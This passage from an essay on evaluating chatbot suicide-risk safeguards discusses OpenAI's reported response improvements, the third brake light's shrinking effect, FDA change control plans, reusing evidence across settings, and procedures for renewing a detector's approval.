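Consent is also difficult. Koko relied on the terms and conditions that users had accepted, while the Dutch researchers asked for consent and let visitors who declined take the ordinary self-test. Asking everyone is more respectful, but people who agree may differ from people who refuse. For a banner, a clear notice with an easy way to opt out seems a reasonable compromise. The exception suggested for shadow running, for anyone a clinician believes is in immediate danger, should apply here too.

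None of these defences would justify giving people a dangerous chatbot without the detector that was the reason for allowing it. For such a chatbot, the holdback group should be people still waiting for access. The trial would then compare the chatbot and its detector with no chatbot, which is the choice the regulator faces.

### OpenAI's 65% to 80%

The 65% reduction in poor replies about suicide, mentioned earlier, comes from an October 2025 announcement by OpenAI. The company said that after an update on 3 October, ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations fell short of desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often than those of the 15 August version of GPT-5. The largest reduction, 80%, was for conversations showing emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI had written detailed descriptions of good and bad responses, used them to help train the model, and then used them to estimate how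 often responses in live traffic still fell short.

OpenAI also gave an automated grader's scores on deliberately difficult conversations, and clinicians' ratings of the new model against the older GPT-4o. Converting the grader's scores into reductions makes the three measurements easier to compare:

| Subject | Difficult tests, automated grader | Live traffic, estimated | Difficult conversations, clinicians, against GPT-4o |
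|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The clinicians' figures are the lowest in every row. This may be partly because they compared the new model with a different predecessor, so the gap doesn't prove that the grader was too generous. All three measurements favour the new model, and it very probably responds better by OpenAI's standard.

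The live figures come from a before-and-after comparison, with no randomly chosen group that kept the old model for the same weeks. OpenAI doesn't say how often the old model fell short, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Its estimate can include only conversations its systems recognised as sensitive. If the model does worst when a user only hints at suicide, many of its worst responses may be missing from both the before and after figures.

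Even a perfect estimate would not measure harm to users, because OpenAI reports nothing about what happened to them. It could have learned more by releasing the update to a random half of users for two weeks and asking both halves a few questions afterwards. Withholding the update from the other half would have raised the ethical problem again, since OpenAI had good reason to think the new responses were better. But a company that already releases updates in stages could at least choose the early users at random.

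Later research has done little to fill the gap. In *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, a review not yet peer-reviewed, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) found 29 papers up to December 2025. Twenty of them only audited chatbots' responses, and the reviewers call for research that follows what happens to users. When OpenAI described a further safeguard in 2026, it again reported internal tests of responses.

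Outcomes need to be measured separately from whether users follow a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 2,302 people in Britain, some of whom discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o. They tended to follow its advice, but their well-being didn't improve. The researchers left out people in crisis on ethical and safety grounds. That was cautious, but if every study does the same, there will be the least evidence about the users whom crisis safeguards are meant to protect.

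### The third brake light

Even a good randomised trial can predict too large an effect. Since the 1986 model year, new American cars have had a third brake light, mounted high in the centre. The government required it after unusually strong evidence. In three fleet trials, two with taxis and one with telephone company cars, the light roughly halved rear impacts. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981) reports that the telephone company trial used 5,400 cars, half of them with the light, over 55 million miles.

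The long-run effect was much smaller. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, the road-safety regulator's own evaluation, analysed police reports from eight states:

| Evidence | Reduction in all rear impacts |
|---|---|
| Three fleet trials, before the requirement | 34% to 36% |
| First official evaluation, summer 1986 | 15% |
| Second official evaluation, 1987 | 11.3% |
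| Kahane and Hertz, 1987 | 8.5% |
| Kahane and Hertz, 1989–95 | 4.3% (2.9% to 5.8%) |

Some of the decline comes from how researchers measured the effect. The reduction of about half applied only to "relevant" crashes, in which the car in front was already braking. These are about two-thirds of rear impacts, so the later figure of 4.3% should be compared with a reduction of about 35% in all rear impacts. *The High Mounted Brake Lamp: The 4% Solution* (1999), a critical paper, compares 4% with an expected 50%, which overstates the shortfall. The fleet trials also relied on crashes that drivers reported to the researchers, while the later studies used police reports.

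The later studies had no random control group. Kahane and Hertz compared cars built just before and after the change, and used crashes that the light shouldn't affect to measure how much each group was on the road. In Florida in 1987, this method made 1986 cars look 7% safer from behind than 1985 cars but 20% worse than 1980 cars, and the light can't have caused both differences. Rear impacts make up a smaller share of an older car's crashes, perhaps because older cars pass to younger and more aggressive drivers. The second official evaluation had assumed that this share changes steadily with age, but it changes little in the first few years. Correcting this mistake accounts for most of the difference between 11.3% and 8.5%.

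Kahane and Hertz used the same method for both periods, so better measurement doesn't explain the fall from 8.5% to 4.3%. The most likely reason is that drivers got used to the light. Few drivers had seen it before the fleet trials, but by 1995 most cars had one. A trial with a few thousand cars couldn't have shown how people would react once the light was common. This explanation is incomplete, since the estimated effect was only 5.1% in 1986, when the light was newest. But an independent study of insurance claims from 1986 to 1991 (Farmer, 1996, *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*) also found a 5% reduction, so the small long-run effect is probably real.

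Requiring the light was still a good decision. Kahane and Hertz estimated that once every car and light truck had one, the lights would prevent at least 92,000 police-reported crashes and $655 million in property damage a year, at a cost of about $206 million. The lights had little or no effect on fatal crashes.

A banner would still be worth keeping after a similar decline, because it imposes little burden and even a small benefit justifies it. But if a detector is the only reason for allowing a dangerous chatbot, such a decline would remove the justification for allowing it. If the detector prevented 90 of 100 serious injuries in a trial and its effect then shrank as much as the brake light's, it would prevent only about 11 of 100.

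The stepped-wedge schedule can give some warning of this. In its last two months every region has the banner, but region A has had it for six months longer than region D. If people are learning to ignore it, calls in region A should fall relative to those in region D, and the operator can see this without removing the banner for anyone.

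## Keeping an approval valid when the model or its use changes

Suppose the detector's trial succeeds and the regulator extends the banner to every adult user. Eight months later, the operator wants to replace the small AI model inside the detector with a newer one. In tests, the new model catches 93% of at-risk users instead of 90%, but it also wrongly flags 2% of users who aren't at risk, up from 1%. Among a million users, it would find 45 more people at risk each week and show the banner to nearly 10,000 more people who don't need it. Only about one alert in 15 would be right, down from one in eight. The trial that supported the approval didn't test this model or a banner that is wrong this often.

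### Why evidence ages

A trial tests one version of a system, with the users and setting it had at the time. Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that a safety argument for machine learning can become invalid when incoming data drift from the training data, or when new requirements and technology make its assumptions false.

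A change outside the detector can have the same effect. If the operator gives the chatbot a new model that asks more personal questions, users will write differently, and the old detector will receive conversations unlike those it was tested on. Users may also get used to the banner, as drivers apparently did to the third brake light. People who want to evade a safeguard tell each other which methods work. A company may also move the detector to a homework chatbot, where teenagers write in slang it has rarely encountered.

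A change rarely makes all the evidence obsolete, so the operator should review the safety case claim by claim. A new detection model needs new evidence that it recognises people at risk, and staff should again rehearse switching it off. Research on crisis services still applies. The banner trial is still evidence of how people at risk respond to the banner, unless the new model's extra false alarms lead them to close it unread.

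New results need their own record, because combining them with old results can hide a sharp fall. If the old model caught 2,160 of 2,400 at-risk conversations and the new one catches 60 of its first 100, the combined rate is still 88.8%. Herd and Heinemann avoid this by attaching a measurement and a threshold to individual claims in the safety case. Confidence in a claim grows slowly while the measurements stay within the threshold and drops immediately when they don't. They chose this immediate drop over exact Bayesian updating and have demonstrated the method only in a driving simulation, with software that detects traffic cones. But the principle is sound for the detector too, because a sudden failure after an update matters more than last year's average.

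### Changes the FDA reviews in advance

If every update needed a new approval, developers would put off improvements. The FDA's answer for medical devices is the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a developer describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Its current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It covers AI in medical devices, so it probably wouldn't apply to a companion chatbot, but a regulator could borrow the method:

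| Part of the plan | What the developer specifies | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, whether it happens automatically, and whether all users get the same version | Retrain the model on recent conversations with adults, up to four times a year |
| Modification protocol | How to collect data, retrain, test and release each change, what results it must achieve, and when to reverse it | Sensitivity no more than 3 percentage points below the original, and no increase in false alarms |
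| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Retraining on recent slang could make the detector worse at understanding older users |

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the FDA has authorised a company's plan for changing a device, the company can make the listed changes without another review, provided it follows the plan exactly. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. In one of the guidance's examples, the maker of a tool for examining skin lesions can use the plan to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but not to add heat imaging or offer the tool directly to patients.

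Even an improvement can fall outside the plan. The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes imaginary software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original, and can release the retrained model if it passes. In a second version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new review before claiming this, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. Likewise, a plan for the detector wouldn't let the operator claim that it predicts suicide attempts. Admitting children or alerting the police would also need a new review.

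The 2024 text also asks developers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. If the test only compared each update with the previous version and allowed a loss of one percentage point of sensitivity, ten updates could take the detector from 90% to 80% without failing. For the same reason, Lonkar recommends a fixed reference for AI agents.

The operator's new model violates the condition on false alarms. The operator could raise the detector's alert threshold until specificity returns to 99%, then check how much sensitivity remains. It would also have to determine whether the plan covers a different model. The FDA recommends that such plans list a limited number of specific changes, so "use whichever model is best next year" would be too vague.

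Retesting takes much less data than the original trial. Suppose the operator runs both models on the same at-risk conversations, and they disagree about 6% of them. It wants an 80% chance of passing a model that is as sensitive as the old one, and at most a 5% chance of passing one that is 3 points worse. It needs about:

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.06 / 0.03² = 410 conversations

Those conversations can't all come from the old detector's alerts, because the old detector would then automatically score 100% and the new one would get no credit for finding people the old one missed. If an AI model grades the results, the operator should also recheck the grader against clinicians, since Lonkar points out that an update can change how well an automated evaluator agrees with its reference.

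The guidance isn't binding, but a company that departs from an authorised plan can make its device legally "adulterated" or "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new review, so a developer can't quietly loosen its own criteria. The method works best for changes that a developer can evaluate with tests. It wouldn't suit a rewritten banner, which the operator would have to compare with the old one on real users.

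### How much of an old record carries over

An operator that moves a safeguard to a new setting could count all, some or none of the safeguard's old record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much to count, using the conservative Bayesian method described earlier. In its example, an autonomous vehicle has driven in a city during autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to know whether it will fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 traffic scenarios in spring and summer.

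For each season, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

After 500 winter scenarios without a failure and no summer driving, confidence that the car will meet the summer target is slightly above 80%. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter driving, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, and further winter driving soon adds almost nothing. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones.

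A simple set of beliefs that meets all of their conditions shows why the old record is worth so little:

| Possibility | Initial probability | Chance of 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both seasons (1 failure in 10,000) | 70% | 89% |
| Unsafe in both seasons (just over 1 in 1,000) | 10% | 30% |
| Never fails in winter, but unsafe in summer | 10% | 82% |
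| Very unsafe in winter (1 in 100), but safe in summer | 10% | Almost 0 |

The winter record is strong evidence against a car that is unsafe in both seasons. It can't count against a car that is unsafe only in summer, however long it gets. Confidence in the summer target is:

0.7 × 0.887 / (0.7 × 0.887 + 0.1 × 0.301 + 0.1 × 0.819) = 0.847

Without the winter record, it would be 82.7%. Both figures are lower than the published ones, which are supposed to be minimums for every set of beliefs that meets the conditions. The published figures therefore seem too high, unless Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used another condition they don't state. Their conclusion still holds, since 1,000 winter scenarios add only two percentage points here.

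The calculation depends on the 90% confidence that the new setting is no worse. If the detector has a clean record of not leaking conversations, an operator could reasonably apply some of that record to a second chatbot that uses the same servers and handles less data. The operator would have little basis for this if the second chatbot sent conversations through another company's systems. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work, so their figures don't apply directly to a new model inside the detector. An operator that believes its new model is no worse has to retest to show it.

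### A renewal procedure

A change control plan deals with the changes a developer expects. The approval also needs terms for unexpected changes and for slow ones that nobody decided to make. For the detector, they might be:

| Question | Terms |
|---|---|
| What triggers a retest? | A new model in the detector or the chatbot; a new language, country or age group; a change of more than 20% in weekly alerts per user; otherwise, 12 months since the last test |
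| Which incidents must the operator report? | Within a day: a leaked conversation, an outage of more than an hour, or a user's death or serious self-harm that it learns about. Every month: missed cases and complaints |
| Who sees the data? | The regulator and an outside evaluator see all test results and incident reports. The public sees the version history, the error rates and a summary of incidents |
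| When does the approval lapse? | After 12 months without a passed retest. A changed version has no approval until it passes, unless a change control plan covers it |
| Who can order a stop? | The operator's engineer or clinician on duty, or the regulator. Restarting requires the evaluator's agreement |

The one-hour limit on outages is based on the number of people the detector correctly flags, which is about 1,350 a week, or eight an hour. In a day-long outage, it would miss nearly 200. Deaths are harder to report because the operator often doesn't know about them. In November 2025, the FDA's advisers recommended that clinicians and patients have a clear way to report harm from therapy chatbots. For companion chatbots, families should have one too. Reports will probably rise once people have a way to make them, and the regulator shouldn't conclude from this that the product has become more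 dangerous.

There is less agreement about who should do the testing. According to the FDA's summary of that meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), Jacobson argued that models change so quickly that developers themselves must test them continuously, with the FDA auditing the process. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent bodies to take part in the monitoring. Two speakers from MIT proposed that developers provide an interface through which outsiders could test a model with simulated crises. Diana Zuckerman of the research centre NCHR doubted that anyone could properly evaluate a system that keeps changing, especially an understaffed agency.

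Zuckerman's doubt is reasonable for a chatbot that changes every week, but less so for the detector, which its operator can leave unchanged between tests. The developer can run routine checks, and an outside evaluator can choose the few hundred conversations for each retest and have clinicians label them. Retesting this way would cost far less than a trial and would keep the developer from choosing easy cases.

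When a new version fails, the operator should usually return to the last approved one instead of switching the detector off. If the operator rents its model from another company, the supplier may withdraw the old version, so the contract should keep it running until its replacement passes. If the whole approval lapses, the fixed helpline link takes over, as under the provisional approval.

### How renewal fails

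The renewal process fails most easily when people relax a threshold after seeing the results. Suppose the plan allows a loss of 3 points of sensitivity and the new model loses 4. Someone will point out that 3 was arbitrary, which is true, and that the new model is cheaper and better in other ways. The same person would probably not have proposed 4 before the test. Lonkar's rule is to fix the margins before anyone sees the results. If a threshold was wrong, the operator can ask the regulator to change it for the next version, but the current version still fails.

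Repeating the test until the model passes has the same effect. A model that is exactly 3 points worse has a 5% chance of passing each test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. In its 2024 text, the FDA allows a repeat only if the developer finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Otherwise, the developer has to record the failure and abandon the change. Developers who use a failed test to improve the model also need new conversations for the next test, because the model has in effect been fitted to the old ones.

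Officials can also base a renewal on reports that count activity, such as the referral count that SB 243 requires. The new model would nearly double that count, almost entirely through false alarms, so an official who relied on it would reward the operator for false alarms. The number of meetings held or tests completed is no better a basis for renewal. The renewal report should begin with the error rates and the results of any comparison with users who didn't have the banner.

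The hardest failure to prevent is keeping a useless safeguard because removing it would look careless. An operator that removes the banner may be blamed for the next death, but if it keeps a banner that helps nobody, no one will blame it for the false alarms, the loss of privacy or the failure to build a better safeguard.

Automatic expiry also helps here. So does replacing the banner, because "we changed to a permanent link after a trial found no benefit" is easier to defend than "we removed the suicide warning". If the evidence is old rather than negative, the operator could show a random tenth of users only the permanent link for a few months and compare the two groups again.
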